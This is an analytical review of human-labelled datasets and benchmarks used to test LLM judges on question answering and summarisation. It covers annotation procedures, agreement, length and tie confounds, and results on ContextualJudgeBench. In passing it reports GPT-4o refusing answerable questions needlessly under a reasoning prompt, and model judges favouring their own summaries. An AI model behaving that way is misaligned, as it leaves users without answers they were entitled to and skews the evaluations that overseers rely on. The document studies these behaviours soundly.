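The same workers also gave direct preferences by comparing four sampled answers to each question. They chose the better answer in each of the six pairs or declared a tie, considering all the errors they could find but not marking them. Of the roughly 17,100 pairs in the training set, 14,981 have a winner and about 12% are ties. Wu and colleagues report that workers agreed more often on each kind of error than on these overall choices.

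Workers marked only one answer to each question, so the marks cannot be used to confirm the preferences pair by pair. Two models, one trained on the marks and the other on the preferences, provide indirect evidence. On 200 test questions, the model trained on the marks made fewer errors of both highlighted kinds. Its answer was more complete on 19.5% of questions, less complete on 9.5%, and tied on the rest. But when workers compared overall quality, they preferred its answer on 30.5% of questions and the other model's on 24.5% (61 questions to 49), a difference that could easily be due to chance. A response can evidently be better on each criterion without people clearly preferring it overall.

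The model trained on preferences made far fewer factual errors than the model it started from, but more errors of irrelevance, repetition or incoherence. This suggests that the workers gave considerable weight to facts and little to conciseness when judging answers overall, although the training method may also have contributed.

A scoring model trained on completeness pairs picked the answer labelled better 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for one trained on overall preferences. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall judgements are more ambiguous. But a program produced the completeness pairs by measuring how far each answer drew on the same passage sentences as the worker's corrected version. Labels made by a fixed rule are probably easier to predict than people's choices.

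### LFQA: what experts said about their choices

LFQA stands for long-form question answering. Benchmarks for LLM judges also use the name for a set of preferences from *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023). The team hired 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the field. The experts compared 140 pairs of answers to questions from two Reddit forums, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each pair. Of these, 75 pairs contained a popular human answer and one by GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), and the other 65 contained a popular human answer and a less popular one. Experts could not declare a tie, but they could mark a choice as difficult, and they wrote a paragraph explaining each choice.

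GPT-3 wrote its answers without retrieved passages, and the experts relied on their own knowledge. The experts' choices therefore reflect factuality and general usefulness, and cannot be used to measure faithfulness to a source context.

Averaged over the seven fields, experts preferred the model's answer 61.8% of the time. The share was 90% in economics and law but 24.4% in history, where the human answers were longest. The number of judgements differed by field, and history had 15 of these pairs and three experts. Counting all 145 judgements equally, experts preferred the model's answer about 54% of the time.

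Xu, Song and colleagues coded the reasons in 50 of the experts' explanations for choosing between a human and a model answer. They also coded 50 explanations by crowdworkers who had judged answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web and cited what it found. The experts mentioned factuality more than any other topic, in 36 explanations, compared with 20 of the crowdworkers'. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. But the most common deciding factor in both groups was how easy the answer was to understand. The groups are only loosely comparable, because they judged different questions and the experts' explanations were more than three times as long, which left more room to mention factuality.

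When crowdworkers commented on facts, they mostly checked whether the cited documents supported a statement (faithfulness), while the experts considered whether it was true. One crowdworker, for example, objected to a claim about chemical bonds because "its sources don't state" it.

Experts in the same field could agree on the facts and still prefer different answers. Two physicists compared explanations of how a loudspeaker produces several frequencies at once. One rejected an answer that used an analogy with ocean waves, because those waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal. The other preferred that answer because the analogy made it easy to picture. Across the four fields with more than one expert, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history.

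Preferences of this kind are more useful for ranking systems than for checking a judge's verdict on one answer. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reaches that conclusion from experts' rankings of long research answers. The overall scores from its benchmark agreed with the experts' preferences nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other, but the scores on individual criteria agreed less well.

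### LFQA in judge tests, and the missing ties

Length is a strong cue in the expert data. Always choosing the longer answer matched the experts on 68% of 129 pairs, almost as often as the best trained metric that Xu, Song and colleagues tested, a fine-tuned GPT-3 model (69%). A judge's accuracy on these pairs therefore means little unless it is compared with the length baseline. Length is a weaker cue in the WebGPT data, where crowdworkers preferred the longer answer only 57% of the time.

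Results are similar on *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a newer and much larger set. GPT-4o predicted people's preferences between long answers with an accuracy of 0.69, and a simple statistical model using rubric scores reached 0.68. Current models may do better, but disagreement among people limits how high the score can go. Pairs of LFQA experts agreed about 80% of the time.

The 129 pairs are fewer than the original 140, probably because pairs on which experts disagreed were removed. Counts in a small follow-up test imply that the two physicists disagreed on 5 of their 20 pairs and the two economists on 6, and removing those 11 leaves 129. An early LLM judge, text-davinci-003, matched the experts on 40 of 49 pairs in the follow-up, which used only pairs on which all the experts in a field agreed. These pairs have the clearest winners, so the result should not be generalised to LFQA as a whole.

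Later tests under the LFQA name appear to use more than the expert data. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 1,059 LFQA pairs, far more than the experts compared. Most of these pairs must come from elsewhere, probably from the thousands of earlier comparisons that Xu, Song and colleagues compiled alongside their own. Non-experts made those comparisons, so a score on this larger set does not measure agreement with experts.

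Girrbach and colleagues left out ties, as Xu, Song and colleagues had done when they compiled the earlier comparisons. This removed about a quarter of the 17,598 comparisons between WebGPT answers, leaving 13,065. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), another test of LLM judges, does not use LFQA but also dropped ties, keeping 10,200 of about 16,000 pairs from a set of user votes called PPE.

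Removing ties makes accuracy simple to calculate but discards many of the pairs that people found hardest to separate. It also means that a judge is not penalised for picking a winner when two answers are equally good. A judge that scores each answer separately can produce ties too, which Girrbach and colleagues broke at random. They point out that if a judge ties on half the pairs, gets 40% right and gets 10% wrong, it then scores 65%, because breaking the ties at random adds 25 points.

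### LFRQA: answers written from several documents

In *RAG-QA Arena*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built LFRQA from RobustQA, an older dataset whose answers were short extracts of up to 16 words. LFRQA has about 26,000 questions, each with one long answer, in seven domains including finance, technology and science. Many of the documents are forum posts or web pages.

Contracted data professionals saw the question and all the relevant documents, with extracts highlighted. They had to combine every extract into one coherent answer and could add other useful details. They cited the documents after each sentence. About 65% of the answers use two or more documents. Han and colleagues instead took the biomedical answers from an existing dataset, BioASQ, without further annotation. These answers average 30 words, compared with 60 to 100 in the other domains.

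The project audited the writers' work instead of measuring agreement between them. Linguists checked a random 10% of each batch for missing extracts, irrelevant content, incoherence and wrong citations. If fewer than 90% of the checked answers passed, the whole batch went back for revision.

### RAG-QA Arena: people and LLM evaluators

RAG-QA Arena compares each model's answer with the LFRQA answer to the same question. The models receive a retriever's five top-ranked passages. To test an LLM evaluator, Han and colleagues collected human verdicts on 700 questions, 100 from each domain. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided, with a tie recorded if there was no majority. They judged mainly on truthfulness and used helpfulness and completeness to separate equally truthful answers. The evaluator, a GPT-4 model from early 2024, received nearly the same instructions.

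The columns for people and the evaluator give the shares of wins for the LFRQA answer, wins for the model and ties.

| Model | People | LLM evaluator | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.1 / 29.9 / 11.0% | 63.1 / 32.0 / 4.9% | 0.44 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 54.4 / 31.7 / 13.9% | 59.7 / 36.9 / 4.4% | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-70B | 65.0 / 24.0 / 11.0% | 71.3 / 24.7 / 4.0% | 0.45 |

The overall shares match well, and the evaluator, itself GPT-4, showed little sign of favouring GPT-4's answers. Agreement on individual pairs was more modest. Kappas of 0.43 to 0.45 correspond to raw agreement of roughly 67% to 74%, depending on whether one calculates chance agreement by answer position or by author. Always choosing the LFRQA answer would have matched people on 54% to 65% of pairs. Ties explain some of the disagreement. Against Mixtral, for example, people declared ties on 13.9% of pairs and the evaluator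 on 4.4%, so they must have disagreed on at least 9.5%.

Neither the people nor the evaluator saw any passages. Han and colleagues left them out because passages add length and may contain wrong information, and because the LFRQA answer was, in their view, a good summary of the documents. The verdicts therefore cannot distinguish a faithful answer from one that is true but unsupported by the passages. People were also told to treat a statement as untruthful if they could not easily tell whether it was true, which may have penalised correct but unfamiliar details.

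The LFRQA writers also had all the relevant documents, while a model whose retriever missed them had to decline or guess. Declining is the faithful choice, but it will usually lose to a full answer. Over the whole test set, Llama-3-70B declined 25.7% of questions and Mixtral-8x22B 9.9%, which may explain part of the gap between them. GPT-4o declined 48.3% of questions when the prompt told it to reason first, and 16.9% without that instruction. Some of the refusals under the reasoning prompt were needless, since in 16 of the 20 that Han and colleagues examined, GPT-4o's reasoning already contained an answer.

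When given ten passages instead of five, GPT-4o won 41.3% of its comparisons with the human-written answers, up from 36.9%, according to the LLM evaluator. The human-written answers are strong, but even models from 2024 often beat them.

### Treating the provided answer as correct

For some pairs in ContextualJudgeBench, Xu, Bansal and colleagues took the human-written answer provided in LFRQA or LFQA as the correct one and had an LLM write a worse response. The LFRQA writers and LFQA experts never saw these rejected responses, so the label is not a human preference from either corpus. It rests on the assumption that the provided answer lacks the fault in question and the new response has it. The benchmark's builders reviewed the faithfulness pairs by hand, which should catch obvious failures, but they were checking labels they had already assigned.

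For LFRQA, the assumption is reasonable but not always true. Linguists examined the answers to 100 questions and rated them 90.8% for completeness and 88.9% for citation accuracy. A statement with a wrong citation may still be true and supported by another document, so the share of unfaithful answers may well be lower than the citation error rate. Small errors can enter when a writer combines statements, as in an example from Han and colleagues. One source gives raising money as the reason for a company to go public, and separately lists easily traded shares as an advantage. The human-written answer joins the two points by giving the ease of trading as the reason that going public raises money. A strict annotator could mark that link as unsupported.

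The generator confound described for RAGTruth is most extreme here. If people wrote every correct answer and an LLM wrote every rejected one, a judge that prefers human-sounding text would score 100%. One remedy would be to have the same LLM rephrase each correct answer without adding a fault, then check that the meaning is unchanged.

The assumption is weaker for LFQA. Its human answers came from Reddit, and GPT-3 wrote the model answers from memory, so neither had to follow a given set of documents. Even a true answer may therefore contain statements that a retrieved passage does not support. An expert's preference also does not guarantee that the chosen answer is sound, since it only had to be better than the alternative. For a question about why people go bald on the top of the head, the expert preferred an answer that covered both hormones and the environment to one that offered a single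 theory, but noted that both had left out genetics, the main cause.

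## FineSurE, UniSumEval and InstruSum: completeness and conciseness labels for summaries

In question answering, the question gives annotators some idea of what an answer should contain, but a general summary comes with no question. FineSurE and UniSumEval use a list of key facts to determine what matters in the document, and InstruSum uses a written instruction from a reader.

### Counting key facts

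A key fact is a short sentence that states one important piece of information and involves at most two or three people, places or things. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses lists of key facts to score summaries in two steps. The first step checks each summary sentence against the document for factual errors. The second records whether the summary conveys each key fact and, if so, in which sentences. The results give three scores, which *UniSumEval* later adopted. Faithfulness is the share of summary sentences without factual errors, completeness is the share of key facts that the summary conveys, and conciseness is the share of summary sentences that convey at least one key fact.

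Each score can be traced to particular sentences and facts, unlike a rating from 1 to 5. But every key fact counts equally, so omitting the death toll from a summary of an earthquake report lowers completeness no more than omitting the name of the nearest town. Conciseness, like faithfulness, depends on how the text is divided into sentences. In the Eiffel Tower example, joining response B's irrelevant sentence to another with "and" would raise conciseness from 2/3 to 2/2 without removing any padding.

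### FineSurE: human and machine key facts

FineSurE is an automatic evaluator that uses an LLM for both steps, and it did not come with new human labels. Song and colleagues tested it on two older sets of news summaries, because no single set had both kinds of label. FRANK has 2,246 summaries with factual errors marked by sentence (Cohen's kappa 0.58). REALSumm has 2,500 summaries from 25 systems, a human list of key facts for each article, and labels for which facts each summary conveys (Krippendorff's alpha 0.66).

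Xu, Bansal and colleagues name FineSurE as a source of completeness pairs for ContextualJudgeBench, and require both summaries in each pair to be fully faithful. The completeness labels presumably came from REALSumm. If so, the faithfulness labels must have come from elsewhere, possibly from a model.

Song and colleagues ran FineSurE on REALSumm twice, once with the human key facts and once with key facts that GPT-4 extracted. They then measured the Pearson correlation (where 1 is perfect) between its scores for individual summaries and the scores from the human labels.

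| Evaluator | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| FineSurE with human key facts | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| FineSurE with GPT-4's key facts | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| G-Eval, an LLM rating without key facts | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Some drop between the first two rows is unavoidable because the human scores are based on the human list. An evaluator with a different list would give different scores even if it matched every fact correctly. A machine-made list still did much better than no list. The source of the key facts made little difference when ranking the 25 systems by average score, but it mattered more for individual summaries, which are what pairs compare.

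### UniSumEval: people check what models propose

*UniSumEval* has human labels for all three scores on the same 2,025 summaries. Nine models each summarised 25 texts from each of nine domains: news, lifestyle advice, government reports, medical papers, science fiction, booking dialogues, everyday conversations, interviews and meetings. The texts are 21 to 10,462 words long. The models range from BART, a small model that predates LLMs, to GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each item.

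Models helped with most of the process. Claude 2.1 looked for hallucinations in summaries of 200 texts per domain, and the team chose 25 per domain from the texts with at least one summary that seemed to contain a hallucination. GPT-4-turbo drafted the key facts, and three other models voted to remove some of them. People then reviewed the remaining 2,673 and kept 2,509. When workers checked a summary sentence for errors, the page highlighted the most similar source sentences and showed Claude 2.1's verdict with a reason.

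Seeing that verdict made workers agree far more often. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28 with highlighting alone, 0.55 with the verdict added, and 0.63 with the reason as well. Workers sometimes overruled the model, rejecting 19.3% of the errors it flagged and finding errors in 2.6% of the sentences it passed. But showing everyone the same verdict can raise agreement without raising accuracy. Workers may well have overlooked errors that Claude 2.1 missed, in which case the labels slightly favour judges that miss the same errors.

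| Task | Measure | Short texts | Long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a sentence for errors | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Matching key facts to sentences | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.61 to 0.80 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Accepting a proposed key fact | Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.67 to 0.98 |

The ranges show variation across domains. Agreement on matching fell as length increased, even though that task uses only the key facts and the summary, not the source text.

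### Who decides which facts are key

The last row of the table covers only whether workers accepted or rejected facts from a list that models had written. They accepted 94% of the facts, but the procedure had no step for adding ones the models had left out, so the row does not show near-consensus about what matters in a document.

Agreement also looks higher because of the measure used. The team chose Gwet's AC1 because it is more robust than kappa-type measures when one label dominates, but this is because it assumes much less agreement by chance. If the majority of the three workers decided each case, the reported figures imply a Fleiss' kappa of very roughly 0.2 to 0.5 on the same votes. Workers seldom objected to a proposed fact, but when one did, the others often disagreed with the objection. People who wrote lists of facts from scratch would probably differ more.

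The prompt for drafting key facts also set a limit of 20 per text. Government reports, which averaged about 6,300 words, had 18 key facts each, while news stories of about 670 words had 11. The limit probably kept some important facts off the longer lists, so a summary would get no credit for including them.

GPT-4-turbo wrote the first draft of the key facts and was also one of the nine summarisers. It came first for completeness (66.3%) and conciseness (85.5%). The labels don't show whether it was the best summariser or did well because its summaries included the facts it had selected for the draft.

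### InstruSum: a reader's instruction

In *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) used instructions to specify which information matters in a summary. They selected BBC news articles of around 1,000 to 1,200 words and wrote instructions for them, such as to summarise the history of a gold mine in bullet points. The resulting dataset, InstruSum, has 100 article-instruction pairs with five summaries each. Four OpenAI models wrote one each, and the fifth was a model's draft that the team had corrected with as few edits as possible.

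Three Mechanical Turk workers ranked the five summaries on overall quality, missing information, irrelevant information and factual consistency. An earlier version of the task used rating scales, but agreement was low. Each task took about 30 minutes, and only about 5% of the workers who took the qualification tests did well enough to be hired.

| Criterion | Agreement on pairs (Krippendorff's alpha) | Pairs tied |
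|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.44 | 13% |
| Missing information | 0.37 | 28% |
| Irrelevant information | 0.26 | 37% |
| Factual consistency | 0.07 | – |

The shares of ties follow from the published average scores. A summary's score is 5 minus the number of summaries ranked strictly above it, so the five scores would average 3 without ties, and every tie raises the average.

Even when an instruction defined what was relevant, workers agreed only moderately on what was missing. Their agreement on factual consistency was close to chance, partly because errors were rare. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues therefore checked the words that workers had marked as false and used the corrected labels. This removes false alarms, but not errors that all the workers overlooked. After the check, 14% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error. In one, GPT-4 added the year 2021 to news that the article dated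 only as "in September".

Overall quality ratings agreed more with ratings of missing information (0.61) than with ratings of irrelevant information (0.41). The workers on QA-Feedback also seemed to give conciseness little weight. LLM evaluators have trouble judging conciseness too. Irrelevant information was the hardest criterion for them on InstruSum, and on UniSumEval their best correlation with human scores in any domain was 0.68 for completeness and 0.51 for conciseness. Part of this weakness probably comes from the labels, since people agree least about irrelevant information.

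### How the scoring rule picks the winner

Suppose a document with ten key facts has two five-sentence summaries. The document supports all five sentences of summary A, but A conveys only six of the key facts, so it scores 1.0 for faithfulness and 0.6 for completeness. The document supports four sentences of summary B, and B conveys nine key facts, so it scores 0.8 for faithfulness and 0.9 for completeness.

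| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two scores | 0.80 | 0.85 | B |
| Average with 70% of the weight on faithfulness | 0.88 | 0.83 | A |
| Faithfulness first, completeness only to break ties | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |

B wins when faithfulness gets less than 60% of the weight. The human labels are the same in every row, so the winner of this derived pair depends partly on the weights the benchmark builder chooses.

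The same thing happens with the average scores of real models. In UniSumEval, Claude 2.1 is slightly more faithful than GPT-4-turbo (97.4% to 96.8%) but much less complete (50.4% to 66.3%). Claude 2.1 ranks higher if faithfulness comes first, but GPT-4-turbo ranks higher on the plain average of all three scores, which UniSumEval uses as its composite (82.9% to 76.0%).

A builder can avoid such conflicts by pairing only summaries that are equal on the higher-ranked criteria. Xu, Bansal and colleagues did this. Both summaries in their completeness pairs are fully faithful, and both in their conciseness pairs are fully faithful and fully complete. A and B could then appear only as a faithfulness pair, with A as the winner. They also compared their faithfulness-first order with InstruSum's overall preferences and found that it fitted them well.

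These filters make the winners clearer but narrow the range of source texts. The average UniSumEval summary conveys only half of the key facts, and only 32% for long reports, papers and stories. Summaries that convey every key fact must come mostly from short texts, so the conciseness pairs probably do too. InstruSum has no list of key facts, so a summary at the top of its ranking for missing information may still be incomplete, even though it left out no more than any of the other four.

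### FineSumFact and long documents

Some labels that benchmarks reuse as human annotations may come from a model. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2024) built FineSumFact, a set of 102,640 summaries of 10,877 documents, in *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback*. Llama-3-70B labelled every sentence using FineSurE's fact-checking prompt. Xu, Bansal and colleagues list FineSumFact among the human annotations behind their faithfulness pairs for summaries. Oh and colleagues also pooled 6,546 human-labelled summaries from earlier work, and the pairs attributed to FineSumFact may come from those. If they come from the model-labelled summaries instead, a judge's score on the faithfulness pairs partly measures agreement with Llama-3-70B.

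That model's labels are not a close substitute for human ones. Its balanced accuracy was 92.0% on FRANK's news summaries but 77.3% on 693 human-labelled summaries that also covered meetings, interviews, laws and medical papers. Oh and colleagues argue that human labels are not much more reliable, citing kappas as low as 0.17 between two attorneys and 0.11 between two doctors. But kappa tends to be low when errors are rare, and only 25 of the 511 sentences kept from the sets these two pairs labelled contain an error.

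*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) merges eight human-labelled sets into LongformFact, which has 1,020 summaries of long documents (news collections, meetings, government reports, scientific papers and short stories). Each summary is labelled either faithful or unfaithful. Where annotators had used a rating scale, only the top score counts as faithful, so a summary with one small error gets the same label as one full of fabricated claims.

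Judges did poorly on this material. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy averaged 64.1% when it saw the full source. Wan and colleagues rearranged the source documents for five of the sets. On one set of news collections, whose original order was already random, accuracy changed by as much as 7.8 percentage points. Presenting two summaries in both orders would not reveal this problem, because the source documents stay in the same order.

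### People and LLM judges rank human and model summaries

Most of these labels concern models from 2024 or earlier. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) adds labels for human-written summaries and summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The human evaluation covered 1,820 sources, including Chinese novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded conference talks and EU laws in 24 languages. For each source, three crowd annotators scored all six summaries from 1 to 5 on informativeness (close to completeness), faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and also ranked them overall. The five models also judged the summaries in the same way. The main results exclude each model's judgements of its own summaries.

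People ranked the human summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time, and the judges did so 70% to 95% of the time. Both groups also rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful. On coherence, people rated GPT-5.4 and Claude 0.13 to 0.25 points above the human writers, while the judges rated Claude 0.12 points above them and GPT-5.4 slightly below. Neither group found a consistent difference in conciseness.

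| Criterion | Human score minus model score, according to the judges | Pairs on which a judge agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | +0.24 to +0.47 | 79% to 84% |
| Faithfulness | +0.34 to +0.53 | 73% to 83% |
| Coherence | −0.12 to +0.15 | 72% to 78% |
| Conciseness | −0.18 to +0.17 | 72% to 78% |

The first range is across the five models and the second across the five judges. The judges could not have reached these levels of agreement just by recognising human writing, because only 5 of the 15 possible pairs for each source include the human summary. A judge that always chose the human summary and guessed on the other ten pairs would agree with people on at most 67% of pairs.

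When Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues included the models' judgments of their own summaries, GPT-5.4 moved ahead of the human writers on coherence and conciseness, and Gemini moved ahead on coherence. The human lead in informativeness and faithfulness shrank but remained for every model. Self-preference is therefore most likely to change which summary wins when the two are close in quality.

The annotators agreed much more closely than those for InstruSum, with alphas of 0.70 to 0.84, partly because of how they were selected. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues admitted only people whose scores correlated well with an expert's, sent reminders when agreement dropped below 0.70, and excluded annotators whose scores differed too much from the rest. This removes careless work, but it can also remove people with a reasonable but different view of what a summary should contain.

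The faithfulness scores may not measure support from the source alone. One of the five datasets, SciNews, pairs scientific papers with news articles written for general readers. On a sample of 24 papers, annotators rated the human-written articles 0.37 points more faithful than the models' summaries. But automatic fact-checkers that could consult only the paper gave the human articles an average of 0.69 out of 1 and the models' summaries 0.74. The human articles' scores recovered once the checkers could also search the web. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues explain that science writers add true background that is not in the paper. If so, the annotators probably accepted such additions as faithful, and a benchmark builder who derived faithfulness pairs from their scores would sometimes label the less faithful summary as the more faithful one.

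## ContextualJudgeBench: 2,000 pairs built from existing labels and model edits

ContextualJudgeBench combines most of the corpora described so far into one test for LLM judges. Xu and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research built it because earlier judge benchmarks focused on tasks such as reasoning and following instructions, where the judge usually has no source context to check. Its 2,000 pairs are divided into eight splits, five for question answering and three for summarisation. Each pair comes with a question or instruction and a source context, which ranges from a few tokens (words or parts of words) to about 10,000. Most contexts come from Wikipedia, web searches, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and news articles.

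### The order of criteria

Xu and colleagues pick the winner of each pair by comparing the responses in a fixed order:

1. If only one response refuses to answer, it wins when the context lacks the answer and loses when the context contains it.
2. If both responses answer, the more faithful one wins.
3. If they are equally faithful, the more complete one wins.
4. If they are also equally complete, the more concise one wins.

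Refusals come first because a system without the necessary evidence can stay faithful only by declining to answer. Summarisation doesn't need this step because the user supplies the document. The judges' prompt explains the order and requires them to choose one response without letting position or length affect the choice.

To check whether people's preferences follow this order, Xu and colleagues used 411 pairs of summaries from InstruSum. The summary with the higher overall score was at least as factual as the other in 94% of pairs, at least as complete in 89% and at least as concise in 74%. (The original wording for the last two figures is "less" missing or irrelevant information, but they probably include ties, which were common on both criteria.)

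The percentages fall in the proposed order, but ties account for much of the first one, for factuality. The factuality score has only two values, and 301 of the 411 pairs tied on it. A winner chosen at random would be at least as factual in all 301 ties and in about half of the other 110 pairs, or 87% of the total. The actual 94% implies that the more factual summary won about 85 of those 110 pairs, just over three-quarters.

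Completeness did at least as well on the same 110 pairs. Among the 301 ties, Xu and colleagues found that the winner was more complete in 91% of pairs and more concise in 79%. Subtracting these from the overall figures leaves about 92 of the 110 pairs in which the winner was at least as complete, though ties may inflate that number. The check supports putting conciseness last, but it doesn't show that people put factuality ahead of completeness. The strict order is still a reasonable policy for RAG systems, where an unsupported statement can do more harm than an omission.

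### How the pairs came about

Xu and colleagues built some pairs from existing human labels and others by having an LLM write a new response or edit an existing one. Their sources include FaithEval, a benchmark with some questions that cannot be answered from the context provided, and MRQA, a collection of reading-comprehension questions.

| Split and number of pairs | Sources | Winner | Loser | Basis of the verdict |
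|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable questions (250) | LFRQA | Provided answer | LLM's refusal | Model-written response |
| Refusal, unanswerable questions (250) | FaithEval | LLM's refusal | LLM's answer | Model-written responses |
| Faithfulness, questions (250) | QA-Feedback, RAGTruth | Faithful response | Unfaithful response | Human labels |
| | LFRQA, LFQA, MRQA | Provided answer | LLM's unfaithful answer | Model-written response |
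| Faithfulness, summaries (250) | FineSumFact, InstruSum, LongformFact, UniSumEval, FineSurE, RAGTruth | Faithfulness of 0.75 or more | Lower faithfulness | Human labels |
| Completeness, questions (250) | QA-Feedback | No missing information | Missing information | Human labels |
| | LFRQA | Provided answer | Answer with some details cut and others expanded | Model edit |
| Completeness, summaries (251) | InstruSum, UniSumEval, FineSurE | More complete, fully faithful | Less complete, fully faithful | Human labels |
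| Conciseness, questions (255) | QA-Feedback | No irrelevant or redundant text | Irrelevant or redundant text | Human labels |
| | LFRQA | Provided answer | Answer with quotations added | Model edit |
| Conciseness, summaries (244) | InstruSum, UniSumEval | More concise, fully faithful and complete | Less concise, fully faithful and complete | Human labels |

The 745 pairs in the three summarisation splits are based on human labels, subject to the doubt about FineSumFact described in the previous section. The 500 pairs in the two refusal splits depend on model-written responses. The remaining 755 pairs are a mixture of the two, and the paper does not break them down by source. Between 37% and 75% of the verdicts are therefore based on human labels.

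**Refusals.** The LLM wrote the refusals for both splits from one prompt, with instructions to name specific missing information and avoid stock phrases such as "I don't know", so even the wrong refusals sound plausible. For example, one question is how to add a line break in a cell in Excel for Mac, and the context lists several keyboard shortcuts that work. The LLM's refusal objects that the context lacks details of the operating system version and the user's settings. Because the refusals in the two splits have the same style, a judge cannot do well on both by always preferring refusals or always rejecting them.

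For the unanswerable questions, a second prompt instructed the LLM to give a specific answer and forbade it to cite a lack of information. One question is how far the largest lake in New Hampshire sits below Lake Kanasatka, and the context gives neither elevation. In the losing response, the LLM acknowledges that the elevations are missing, then supplies approximate figures from memory and calculates a difference of 6 feet. This response breaks the rule that the answer must come from the context, but many readers would find it more useful than the winning refusal.

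**Faithfulness.** The prompt for unfaithful answers allowed the LLM to write something true, as long as the context did not support it. A judge that checks answers against its own knowledge may therefore accept both responses, so the pairs test whether the judge checks them against the context.

In the summarisation split, the winning summary need not be fully faithful. A four-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0.75 and can still win against a lower-scoring one. This is consistent with the judge's prompt, which asks for the "more faithful" response. But a judge that first decides whether each summary is faithful would fail both and have to choose between them some other way. Xu and colleagues tried a prompt that required this yes-or-no verdict on each response, and scores hardly changed. They suggest that the unfamiliar format cancelled out any gain. Pairs with an imperfect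 winner may also have contributed.

**Completeness and conciseness.** To make an answer less complete, the LLM removed important details and added "unnecessary or redundant details" to keep the length similar. This also makes the answer less concise, so a judge can pick the right winner by assessing only conciseness, which a separate split is meant to test.

To make an answer less concise, the LLM added direct quotations from the source. In a QA-style example of these pairs from the paper, the question is who wrote the song "If I Could Only Win Your Love". Both responses name the Louvin Brothers and mention Emmylou Harris's later hit version, but the rejected response adds the release date, the album and its position in two charts.

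*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) pairs original grounding material with an altered version that contains a contradiction in one known place. ContextualJudgeBench covers a wider range of faults, including ones that real systems produced, but the two responses in a pair often differ in several ways at once.

### Results for models from early 2025

Xu and colleagues posted their results in March 2025, so the models scored in this subsection are now well behind the best. They tested 11 judges fine-tuned for evaluation, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, and 9 general models. The main score is consistent accuracy, on which random guessing would get 25%.

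The best model was o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The best fine-tuned judge was SFRJudge-70B, which shares two authors with the benchmark. The table also includes two specialised tools. RAGAS scores single RAG responses on several criteria, and MiniCheck estimates the probability that a source supports a text.

| Split | o1 | SFRJudge-70B | RAGAS | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
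| Refusal, answerable | 96.0% | 87.6% | 62.4% | 93.6% |
| Refusal, unanswerable | 48.4% | 32.4% | 60.0% | 20.4% |
| Faithfulness, questions | 84.4% | 60.8% | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2% | 54.8% | 54.4% | 70.4% |
| Completeness, questions | 48.4% | 40.8% | 22.4% | – |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7% | 53.4% | 23.1% | – |
| Conciseness, questions | 15.3% | 44.7% | – | – |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0% | 36.1% | – | – |
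| Average | 55.3% | 51.4% | – | – |

With about 250 pairs in a split, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so small differences within a row mean little.

The two refusal splits are best read together, because a judge that always prefers the response that answers would score 100% on the answerable questions and 0% on the unanswerable ones, an average of 50%. By that standard, o1 did fairly well with an average of 72%, but the fine-tuned judge Skywork-70B scored 82.4% and 11.2%, an average of 46.8%.

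Training a model to judge seems to increase this preference for answers. Llama-3.1-70B scored 59.6% on the answerable questions and 48.0% on the unanswerable ones. SFRJudge-70B, which was fine-tuned from it, did much better on the answerable questions and much worse on the unanswerable ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the training data for judges contains few correct refusals. Models can also prefer refusals. When prompted to focus on whether a refusal was valid, Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.6% on the unanswerable questions and 0% on the answerable ones.

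MiniCheck's lead on the faithfulness of summaries is smaller than it looks. It scores each response separately, so the order of presentation cannot affect its choice, and random guessing would give it 50% rather than 25%. It is fairer to compare MiniCheck with a judge's accuracy in a single run. In o1's better run overall, where the correct response always came second, o1 scored 66.8% on summaries and 90.0% on questions. MiniCheck scored 70.4% and 83.2%, slightly ahead on summaries and behind on questions. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model that only checks whether the context supports a response was competitive with the best general model of the time.

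RAGAS did badly on completeness, partly because Xu and colleagues applied the criteria to its separate scores in order. Its completeness score decided a pair only when both responses had the same faithfulness score.

The average gives each split nearly the same weight, so the two conciseness splits make up a quarter of it. Without them, o1 averages 66.7%, DeepSeek-R1 61.4% and SFRJudge-70B 55.0%. With them, DeepSeek-R1 and SFRJudge-70B are almost level, at 51.9% and 51.4%. A developer who cares mainly about unsupported statements should therefore use the faithfulness splits instead of the overall ranking.

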